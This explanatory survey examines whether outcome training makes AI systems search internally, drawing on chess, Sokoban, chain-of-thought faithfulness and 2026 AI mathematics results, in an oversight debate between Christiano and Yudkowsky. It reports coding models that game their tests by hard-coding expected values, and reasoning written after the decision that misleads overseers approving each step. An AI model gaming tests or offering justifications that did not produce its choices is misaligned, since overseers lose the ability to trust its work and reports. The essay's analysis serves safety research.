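To find out why, the researchers had another language model look for four habits in the chains of thought: checking intermediate results, backtracking from an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before it received any rewards, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rarely backtracked.

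Habits such as backtracking seem to have caused the difference between Qwen and Llama. Gandhi and colleagues briefly trained Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show these habits, then repeated the outcome training. When the solutions included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. When the examples were the same length but filled with placeholder text, Llama scored only roughly 30% to 35%, so longer output alone was not enough. Incorrect solutions that showed the habits worked as well as correct ones.

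Llama also caught up without Countdown examples, after further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text. The researchers had selected this text for the habits and rewritten it as questions, thoughts and answers. A control set without the habits helped little. The models therefore picked up the habits by imitation, and rewards determined which ones lasted. When Llama had learned all four habits, outcome training strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

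Backtracking is search over outcomes when the model abandons an attempt because of its result. Correcting an arithmetic mistake doesn't qualify, because a reader can see that the step is wrong without knowing where it leads. In Countdown, though, an attempt can fail even when every step is sound. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a model might work out that 30 + 25 − 3 × 4 = 43, drop that expression only because the result is too high, and try (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 instead. Later in training, Qwen often stopped commenting on its failures and listed attempts until one worked.

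So the model learned by imitation to search over outcomes. This works well in Countdown because the model can compare each result with the target. In planning transit, where there is no such target, a model with the same habits could check its steps but would have to guess what they would lead to.

### Written look-ahead that barely affects the choice

A model can also write out a search and then make little use of it. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models playing four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They chose this game because models are less likely to have memorized it than chess or Go. For 14 models whose full chains of thought were available, they used GPT-5 to turn each chain into a tree of the moves and replies in it.

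Models that wrote larger trees tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B also won more on its high-effort setting than on its medium one, with the same weights. But the trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.8 moves (counting each player's turn as one), compared with 4 to 6 for human players in earlier research. Considering more first moves predicted a higher win rate, and adding search depth did not improve the prediction.

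Chen and colleagues then tested whether the deeper parts of the tree influenced the choice of move. Suppose move A leads to a position that looks worth 5, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to 1. Move B looks worth 3, and the best reply reduces it to 2. A player who considers the replies picks B, while one who ignores them picks A. The researchers fitted a formula for each kind of player to the language models' moves. For every model, the formula that ignored replies predicted the moves better. On turns where the two formulas disagreed and one was right, the formula that ignored replies was right 1,236 times and the other 512 times. Removing selected paragraphs from the chains of thought also suggested that the choice depended mostly on shallow look-ahead.

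These models compare options by their results, but mostly by how the board looks after one move. The finding depends on a simple scoring formula used in place of each model's own judgment of a position. The finding also doesn't cover the leading closed models, whose developers release only summaries of their reasoning.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Researchers use other methods to study search in the activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from the activations. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not be using it. Activation patching tests whether the network uses it. The researcher runs the network on two slightly different inputs, copies some of the activations from the second run into the first, and sees whether the output changes. Ablation removes activations instead of replacing them.

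Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied all three to the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally uses tree search, but they studied only its network, which picks a move in a single pass. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4.

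If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the third move of the sequence lands. Leela stores separate activity for each square of the board, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. Patching the third move's square in a middle layer reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by an average of 0.55.

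They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe identified where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

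This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead along one sequence of moves. Search also requires comparing sequences, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favor the first move of the other, as expected if it was comparing the two. Cruz also found faint traces of the seventh move, but could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

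Looking ahead does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the same network favored after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network favored the winning move at a middle layer but replaced it in the final output, usually with a quieter one. It still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. When the researchers steered it away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of them, so a learned bias toward safe moves had overridden a correct calculation.

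How Leela learned to look ahead bears on Christiano's proposal. The network learned mainly by imitating moves that an earlier network had chosen with the help of tree search, although it also learned to predict who would win. Its training data did not include the steps of that search, yet it still developed look-ahead. Training by imitation can therefore still produce a model that searches internally, at least when the answers it copies came from a search. Looking a few moves ahead in chess is very different from the dangerous optimization that worried Yudkowsky, but anyone carrying out Christiano's plan would have to check for internal search rather than assume its absence.

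### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Outcome training can produce something closer to a full search. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works and no search procedure, but its network runs three rounds of computation before each move.

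Bush and colleagues counted the agent as planning if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on the results. They trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the probes' outputs traced whole routes from boxes to targets.

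These routes grew over successive rounds of computation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the agent began with a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, the routes predicted its later behavior more accurately. The agent began to benefit from this extra time at about the same point in training that the routes appeared.

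To test whether the routes controlled the agent, the researchers designed levels with a short way and a long way to the same goal. They altered the activations so that the internal plan avoided the short way and began with the long one. Altering the last layer made the agent walk the long way 98.8% of the time and push a box the long way 80.6% of the time. Random changes of similar size had the same effect 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

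This is probably the best evidence that rewards can produce internal search without anyone programming it. The evidence that the agent evaluates its routes is weaker because it consists mostly of examples. The network's layout also matched the Sokoban board square for square, which made planning easier for the researchers to find and probably easier for the agent to learn. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

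### What is known about language models

In principle, a language model could search in a similar way. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows how to build a k-layer transformer that looks 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead in a network of connected points, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. It also proves that ordinary training can reach this design if the worked examples are suitable.

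Most of the direct evidence from real language models is about rhyme. In 2025, researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, it already had patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit". The model ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that pattern, it ended the line with "habit" instead. In a sample of 25 poems, they inserted an unrelated word as the target, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

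Other models often encode the same information without using it in this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger ones, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. But patching the activity there changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the time. The others, including Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, continued to rely on the last word of the first line. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* similarly reports that models often identify a rhyme early but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

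Choosing a rhyme in advance is planning, but it involves very little search. Having two candidate words active at once does not show that the model compared the lines each would lead to. These studies also don't show what outcome training contributes.

Very little published work examines whether outcome-trained language models search internally. One exception is *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026), which used GRPO to train models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. Depending on the model and setup, the trained models chose the best move 27% to 76% of the time, compared with at most 8% for untrained models answering in the same format. After training, the best model internally represented the stage of the game much more strongly, but this information was already in the prompt. It still represented strategic facts, such as whether the player had to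 block a threat, only weakly. When a board was rotated or reflected, the trained models made the corresponding move only slightly more than half the time.

Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to use the information in the prompt better. That seems right for these models, but a faint signal is weak evidence that they did not search. The task also did little to encourage search, because the reward only compared the model's move with the best move, which a program had already worked out for every position. The largest outcome-trained models, which matter most to the dispute, could be very different.

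### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Chain-of-thought text is useful to an overseer only if the answer depends on it. Wen and colleagues found that outcome training makes sound reasoning more common, but this doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning, because a model can write a sound argument for an answer it would have given anyway.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) introduced two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. To compute the first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut off the chain of thought after each token and made the model answer immediately. They then compared the probability of the model's original answer at that point with its probability after the full chain, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and averaged the result over all the cuts. CIR is zero if the answer's probability stays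 the same throughout the chain. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the chain and 90% for the second, CIR is about 0.27 with base-2 logarithms, or 0.18 with natural ones.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could follow the argument. A program deletes the final answer from the chain of thought, and another language model tries to work out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without. SR is the share of cases where the two attempts agree. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with steps missing, so a low score is a bad sign.

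Training an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, with rewards for correct answers, lowered CIR on 19 of them and SR on 17. On 18 of the 40, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model had largely settled on its answer before it started to reason. Both measures rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On a geometry task, for example, the model wrote out intermediate results that led to the answer. On a matrix-rearrangement task, it became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

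A second experiment supports this reading. Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer immediately, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with reasoning (5 points better on average). On the other tasks, training with reasoning was 18 points better. So the model did need its chain of thought on some tasks, and the two measures predicted fairly well which ones.

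A little imitation before outcome training improved the reasoning considerably. On eight of the worst tasks, the researchers first trained the model on 64 chains of thought from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. After outcome training, CIR was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Rewarding CIR or SR directly, alongside correct answers, also raised both measures and did not clearly reduce accuracy. This is good news for Christiano, because it suggests that developers can often make reasoning readable and relevant without giving up the gains from outcome training. But they have to aim for it, and the experiments used small models on puzzles that often required no written reasoning.

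Difficulty seems to matter in other models too. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares what probes can read from a model's activations with what its text reveals. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the probes could often identify the final answer almost from the start, long before the text indicated it. On harder science questions, the probes were much less accurate at first and improved gradually as the model wrote. This suggests that the writing contributed more to the answer when the question was hard.

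Models make some decisions before writing the reasoning that appears to lead to them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the model's activations toward the opposite decision, the decision reversed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought then often justified the new choice. An overseer who approved every step of such a chain could be approving a justification rather than the cause of the decision.

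### When models game their tests

Outcome-trained coding models sometimes pass the tests without doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that hard-codes the tests' expected values. This differs from an ordinary bug that a thin test suite misses, because the program is fitted to the tests.

Such behavior is a sign that the model was trained on outcomes. If one program did the task and another only returned the expected values, GRPO would reinforce both equally. A person reading the code would probably reject the second program, so training on steps that people approved would have discouraged it. This is the problem in Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example.

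However, gaming a test does not prove that the model searches internally. The model may have found the trick by chance during training, received a reward, and kept it as a habit. Or it may choose the trick each time because it predicts that the trick will pass the test. Either way, it would write the same program. A habit would be more likely to appear where it doesn't help, such as in tasks without tests, while a model that searched could devise a new trick for an unfamiliar kind of test. But even a new trick might be an old habit applied more broadly, and a chain of thought that describes the plan might not have produced the program. The strongest evidence would come from an experiment like the one on the Sokoban agent. Researchers would change the model's internal prediction of the test result and see whether it still chose the trick.

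## Did AI's new mathematical results come from search against a checker?

A model can pass a thin test suite with incorrect code, but getting a false proof past a proof checker is much harder. The best known checker is Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Mathematics is therefore the clearest place to look for search over outcomes, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. Lean may have guided the systems to those proofs, or it may only have confirmed proofs they had already found.

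### Two systems built around a checker

People write Lean proofs with tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved. For example, if the goal is to show that the first n odd numbers add up to n², the induction tactic replaces it with two smaller goals, the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for such proofs much as AlphaGo Zero searches for moves. The goals still to be proved correspond to the board position, each tactic corresponds to a move, and the network's value output estimates how much of the proof is left. When a tactic splits a goal in two, AlphaProof has to prove both.

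Few people had written Lean proofs of competition problems, so DeepMind had a language model translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing 80 million statements without proofs, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. Bad translations did little harm, because a mistranslated problem was still a precise statement, and Lean could check a proof or disproof of it.

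On the hardest problems, AlphaProof earned no rewards at first, so it generated many variants of the target problem, such as special cases, and continued its reinforcement learning on them before returning to the original. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some proofs took up to three days.

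AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for programs instead of proofs. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database, gives them to a Gemini language model with their scores, and prompts it to change them. It runs and scores each new version and keeps the high-scoring ones as material for later rounds, without anyone judging whether the changes make sense.

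Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method that also worked on matrices cut into blocks dated from 1969 and needed 49. By cutting a large matrix into 16 blocks, each of those into 16 more, and so on, the new method can multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^(log 48/log 4), or n^2.79, operations.

Both systems depend on a checker throughout. AlphaProof used Lean's proof checks to train its network and to determine when its search stopped, and AlphaEvolve needs a score at every step.

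### Olympiad gold in ordinary prose

At the 2025 Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limits and without Lean.

OpenAI's Olympiad model was a general reasoning model, and the reinforcement learning system behind it had also helped train a web-browsing agent and a model for programming contests. According to The Decoder, prediction markets and the mathematician Terence Tao had seemed to assume that an Olympiad model would need training on Olympiad proofs with expert feedback at every step. Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* puts the model's thinking time at around a hundred minutes and mentions general techniques for handling tasks that are hard to verify.

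OpenAI did not disclose how it rewarded prose proofs in training or how it chose which attempts to submit. If a second model graded the proofs, that was still search over outcomes, but with a scorer that makes mistakes. The medals show that a model can find hard proofs without an exact checker at test time.

### Sixty agents and the zeta function

The fullest account of an AI discovery in mathematics is Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of those zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

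None of Claude's first 650 ideas worked. On a second attempt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. Two of them developed the key ideas, 13 contributed suggestions, and 30 tried to come up with new ideas and failed. Another 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. The employee mostly sent messages of encouragement.

The subagents selected ideas by running thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and by refereeing each other's work. A numerical check can refute a false inequality in seconds, but passing the check doesn't prove the inequality. The Lean version came later, while two of Anthropic's mathematicians were already studying the paper.

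Most of the ingredients were already known. A recent series of papers had shown how to use a 1973 technique without assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude combined that work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Its own contribution was to treat the zeros on and off the critical line together in a single quadratic form and write down an inequality for that form's rank.

This looks a lot like the bureaucracies that Christiano described, with copies of one model dividing a problem and judging each other's contributions. But part of the system's strength was plain repetition. Of the 60 copies, 45 were looking for ideas or helping with them, and only two of those 45 developed the ideas that worked.

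### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A $1 million Millennium Prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes work managed partly by people and partly by machines. Staff gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, asking some to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one in about 50 hours, showing that a fluid without viscosity can blow up even with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result to build on.

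The staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had received such guidance. It had about 10,000 agents and produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about 48,000 tokens per message. That is the length of a short book, so each agent did a lot of thinking between messages, which makes Yudkowsky's one-day workers a poor model for this.

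OpenAI does not disclose how anyone decided which insights were useful. Lean could not have helped much with that, because it can confirm a finished proof but can't measure how promising a partial one is. By OpenAI's account, Lean confirmed the proof after the agents had finished, when another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version. The only outcome that clearly steered the search was the easier theorem, which led staff to bet on Navier–Stokes.

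People devised the overall strategy. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out how to layer infinitely many well-behaved flows so that their combination blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force was too rough to qualify for the prize. The missing step was to construct layers whose combined force is also smooth.

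Whether the agents found that step unaided is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI models, including OpenAI's, to prove a blowup without viscosity but with an outside force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted the same method. OpenAI says that rumors of a solution prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The layering strategy was already public either way, so the dispute affects only how much credit the agents deserve for the last step.

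### The matrix multiplication exponent

The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest number such that two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω operations. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The best earlier bound was about 2.371.

Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) explain the proof in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*. The proof starts from an old observation about multiplying polynomials. Two polynomials with a coefficients each have a² pairs of coefficients to combine, but 2a − 1 multiplications are enough. One evaluates both polynomials at 2a − 1 points, multiplies the two values at each point, and works out the product from the results. The proof then converts polynomial multiplication into matrix multiplication in several steps. In one of them, a single long polynomial multiplication carries out three shorter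 ones, where an obvious split would yield two.

The bound follows from how much matrix multiplication these exchanges yield. Call the product of a matrix multiplication's three dimensions its volume. An n-by-n multiplication then has volume n³ and costs about n^ω, which is the volume to the power ω/3. According to Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, the exchanges force growth of a^(4/3). If about 2a multiplications buy a volume of a^(4/3), then, leaving out factors that grow more slowly,

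(a^(4/3))^(ω/3) ≤ 2a

For large a, this requires 4ω/9 ≤ 1, so ω ≤ 9/4.

Infinitely many exchanges are available, and Amanov and colleagues call finding the best combination "a daunting task". A theory that Volker Strassen developed in the 1980s turns this task into an optimization problem that people can solve exactly. Amanov and colleagues also proved that these particular exchanges can't give a result better than 9/4.

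Unlike AlphaEvolve, which scores one explicit method at a time, OpenAI's proof showed that good methods exist without constructing one. A constructive version came only later, in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026). On November 24, OpenAI released a proof of the lower bound, that no method can beat 9/4. Scoring individual methods is even less able to establish this result, because it covers every possible algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the argument that a faster algorithm would let someone repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows.

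The October proof combines new ideas with interpolation and Strassen's theory, which are decades old. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) single out one central ingredient, a way to separate blocks of a computation that share an input. Xie considers the argument new for this problem but notes that it follows a template from another 2026 paper, which OpenAI's manuscript doesn't cite.

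Xie's survey covers 38 of the 372 groups of related manuscripts in OpenAI's October release. The most common pattern in the survey is an established theorem applied in a setting where nobody had used it before. For example, the proof that a famous object called Thompson's group F is not amenable relies on a 1983 theorem about maps that have no approximate fixed points. Xie classifies other techniques as new, including some used on famous problems. These classifications are provisional because they come from AI readings with incomplete literature searches. The sample also favors prominent problems.

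By Xie's count, only 19 of the 38 main results had a Lean proof, so OpenAI's models wrote many complete arguments that Lean had never accepted. Some of these were wrong. After someone found a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts that had no Lean proof.

### The invariant subspace problem

An operator sends each vector in a space to another vector. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space of quantum mechanics, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a five-page proof by an internal version of Claude that the answer is no.

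*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports the paper's disclosure that on November 5, while already working on the problem, Claude read a construction from OpenAI's October release. The construction concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which every operator that commutes with T must also preserve. That was an easier target, because an operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have invariant ones. Claude had its proof nine days later.

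Both constructions build an operator out of blocks. OpenAI's construction separates the blocks with projections that commute with the operator. This method could not settle the harder problem, because if a projection P commutes with the operator T, then T(Px) = P(Tx), so T maps P's range into itself and that range is an invariant subspace. Claude's construction instead links copies of the same block through small perturbations. Its proof therefore recombines existing ideas with one essential change, and the source it built on was only a month old and written by an AI.

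Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and the release included a Lean proof. Go Check Yourself reran that proof through three separate checkers and confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert space (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

### What the laboratories have not disclosed

| Result | What divided the work | What chose among attempts | Known role of Lean |
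|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function | Claude, among about 60 subagents | Numerical checks and review by subagents | Confirmation |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI staff, then agents within groups | Staff and Codex, by undisclosed criteria | Confirmation |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Confirmation |
| Invariant subspace problem | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Confirmation |

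Agents may have used Lean along the way in the last two cases. Lean can certainly guide work when the outline of a proof is already known. Anthropic had agents formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in under two weeks by splitting it into smaller theorems, closely following Andrew Wiles's published proof.

The laboratories also rarely publish their failures. In August OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, each solved for less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the system usually succeeds or solved ten problems out of hundreds by luck.

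The largest gap in the evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed how they trained these internal models. A model that never uses Lean during a discovery may still have learned which steps are promising from millions of rewards for checkable answers. The evidence therefore rules out a proof checker as the main guide only for the final search in the two better-documented cases.

### Fields without a checker

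Even without Lean, a reviewer can check a mathematical result by checking each step of its proof, because if every step is valid, the conclusion is true. Transit planning lacks this advantage, since a plan can fail even when every step looks reasonable. In mathematics, checking step by step let subagents referee each other usefully and let people rework the 9/4 proof within weeks.

Even in mathematics, review without a proof checker is slow and fallible. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems for a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that correctness is hard to establish for these problems without expert review. OpenAI first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after mathematicians examined the answer. Generating more attempts would only have given the experts more to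 review.

For another old conjecture, OpenAI released a prompt that told its model to delegate work to as many as 64 agents. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* notes that combining the work of many communicating AIs is a known way to reduce false proofs. This method doesn't need an exact checker, so it could also be used for a legal argument or a scientific explanation. But the agents may all make the same mistake, just as the self-scoring models kept preferring the same wrong answers.

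A checker also needs a precise statement to check. No machine confirms that the Lean theorem about invariant subspaces means the same as the one in Claude's paper, and their constructions of the operator differ slightly. A specialist can compare them in an afternoon or so. To check the transit plan, someone would first have to state exactly what makes a plan good, and Christiano wanted the overseer to make that judgment.

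## How capable are systems in which only single steps are judged?

Christiano's program needs systems that become very capable while an overseer judges only single steps and nothing scores the final result. The 2018 experiments by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei are probably still the purest test of this, because their model started untrained and never received a reward for a correct final answer.

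### Who split the problems in 2018

The hand-written program that stood in for the overseer used very different rules for the five tasks. In one task, the model had a table that assigned −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits, and had to add up the values of all the strings that matched a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where an asterisk can be either digit. The program replaced the first asterisk with a 0 and then with a 1, got each sum from a copy of the model, and added the two.

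The shortest-path task has no rule this neat. To find the first step of a route, the program gets one suggestion from the model and a second either from the model or by picking a random neighbor of the starting point. If both suggestions are real neighbors, the model estimates how far each is from the destination, and the program returns the one with the lower estimate. This is a small search over outcomes, scored by the model's own estimates, so even the original demonstration of amplification relied on more than chaining familiar steps.

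Christiano and colleagues did not need an outside reward, partly because the model always received correct answers to the simplest questions, such as whether two points are connected. It built its estimates of long distances from shorter ones, and the shortest were known to be correct. The model still lost some accuracy each time a question was split, because answering a question about more shuffles requires several correct answers about fewer shuffles.

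### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a later system that shows how to stop such losses from building up. MAKER solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

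MAKER uses a fresh call to a language model for each move. The call receives the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position, and it returns the next move and the new position. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would make its first mistake after about 1,000 moves on average, so MAKER chooses each move by vote, sampling answers until one is k votes ahead of every other.

To see how large k has to be, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all the wrong votes back the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains n wrong votes, it contains n + k right ones, so its probability is pⁿ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pⁿ(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second,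 whatever n is. The same must be true of all such sequences together, so

odds that the right answer wins = (p/(1 − p))ᵏ

With p at 0.99, each extra vote in the margin multiplies the odds by 99. A margin of 3 would get through a million moves without an error 36% of the time, and a margin of 4 would do so 99% of the time. For s steps, the chance of any error is roughly s × ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. Keeping it below a small number ε requires

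k ≥ ln(s/ε) / ln(p/(1 − p))

The margin k therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s. At p = 0.99, going from a thousand steps to a million adds about 1.5 votes to the margin. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to s ln s.

This works only if the pieces are small. If one call had to write 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right, and the system would take a very long time to get matching votes. Small pieces also explain why voting succeeded here but leveled off on competition mathematics. The model's most common answer is often wrong for a whole problem but almost always right for a single Hanoi move.

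Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, and a voting margin of 3. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One move took 18 rounds of voting, because errors were not fully independent and some positions produced far more of them than others. MAKER also discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. The error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten when answers ran beyond about 700 tokens.

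The big limitation is that every prompt contained the strategy. The standard strategy is to move the smallest disk in a fixed direction every other turn and make the only other legal move in between, so the model never has to choose between two sound moves. In the earlier example, where only one of 1,024 sound paths reaches the goal, voting on whether each step is sound would not find that path.

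Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "execution" from "insight" and set out to test only execution. They point out that models usually suggest the solution strategy themselves when the prompt leaves it out, but the puzzle's solution is in many textbooks. In preliminary work, they used some model calls to propose ways to split a problem and others to vote on the proposals. They call the results on multiplying large numbers promising, though multiplication also has a well-known method.

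MAKER also resembles Yudkowsky's picture of short-lived agents carrying out a program's instructions, where the capability comes from the program. Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting work into tiny tasks makes AI safer, since each model call is given very little information and is easy to audit. That seems right when the plan is a harmless puzzle solution, but if the plan itself were harmful, voting on each step would only make its execution more reliable.

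### Rewarding steps in training

MAKER doesn't change the model's weights. Developers can also judge steps during training, which is closer to what Christiano had in mind. Uesato and colleagues proposed this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), to encourage good reasoning with more detailed feedback than a grade on the final answer.

Lightman and colleagues then compared a verifier trained on whether each solution's final answer was correct with one trained on people's judgments of every step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the advantage of judging steps at about 8%, which it estimates was worth as much as an eightfold increase in training computation. This is encouraging, but people had to label the steps, and the comparison tested the model that scores solutions, not the one that writes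 them.

The person who designs the steps can also bring in knowledge of outcomes. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a developer split science questions into smaller tasks, checked the output of each one, and improved the split. The developer always had the correct answer to compare with. The final split was therefore chosen partly for its results, even if every judgment was about a single step.

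On the theoretical side, Jia and colleagues showed why final results can be nearly as informative as feedback on each step. Suppose a developer knows only the total reward for each attempt. The developer can look for a set of step rewards that add up to the right total on every recorded attempt, then train on these estimates as if someone had supplied them. For N attempts of H steps each, leaving out constants and logarithms, the error in judging a new policy is at most

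H^(3/2) × √(C/N)

C measures how well the recorded attempts cover the new policy's behavior. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some situation more often than the recorded attempts did.

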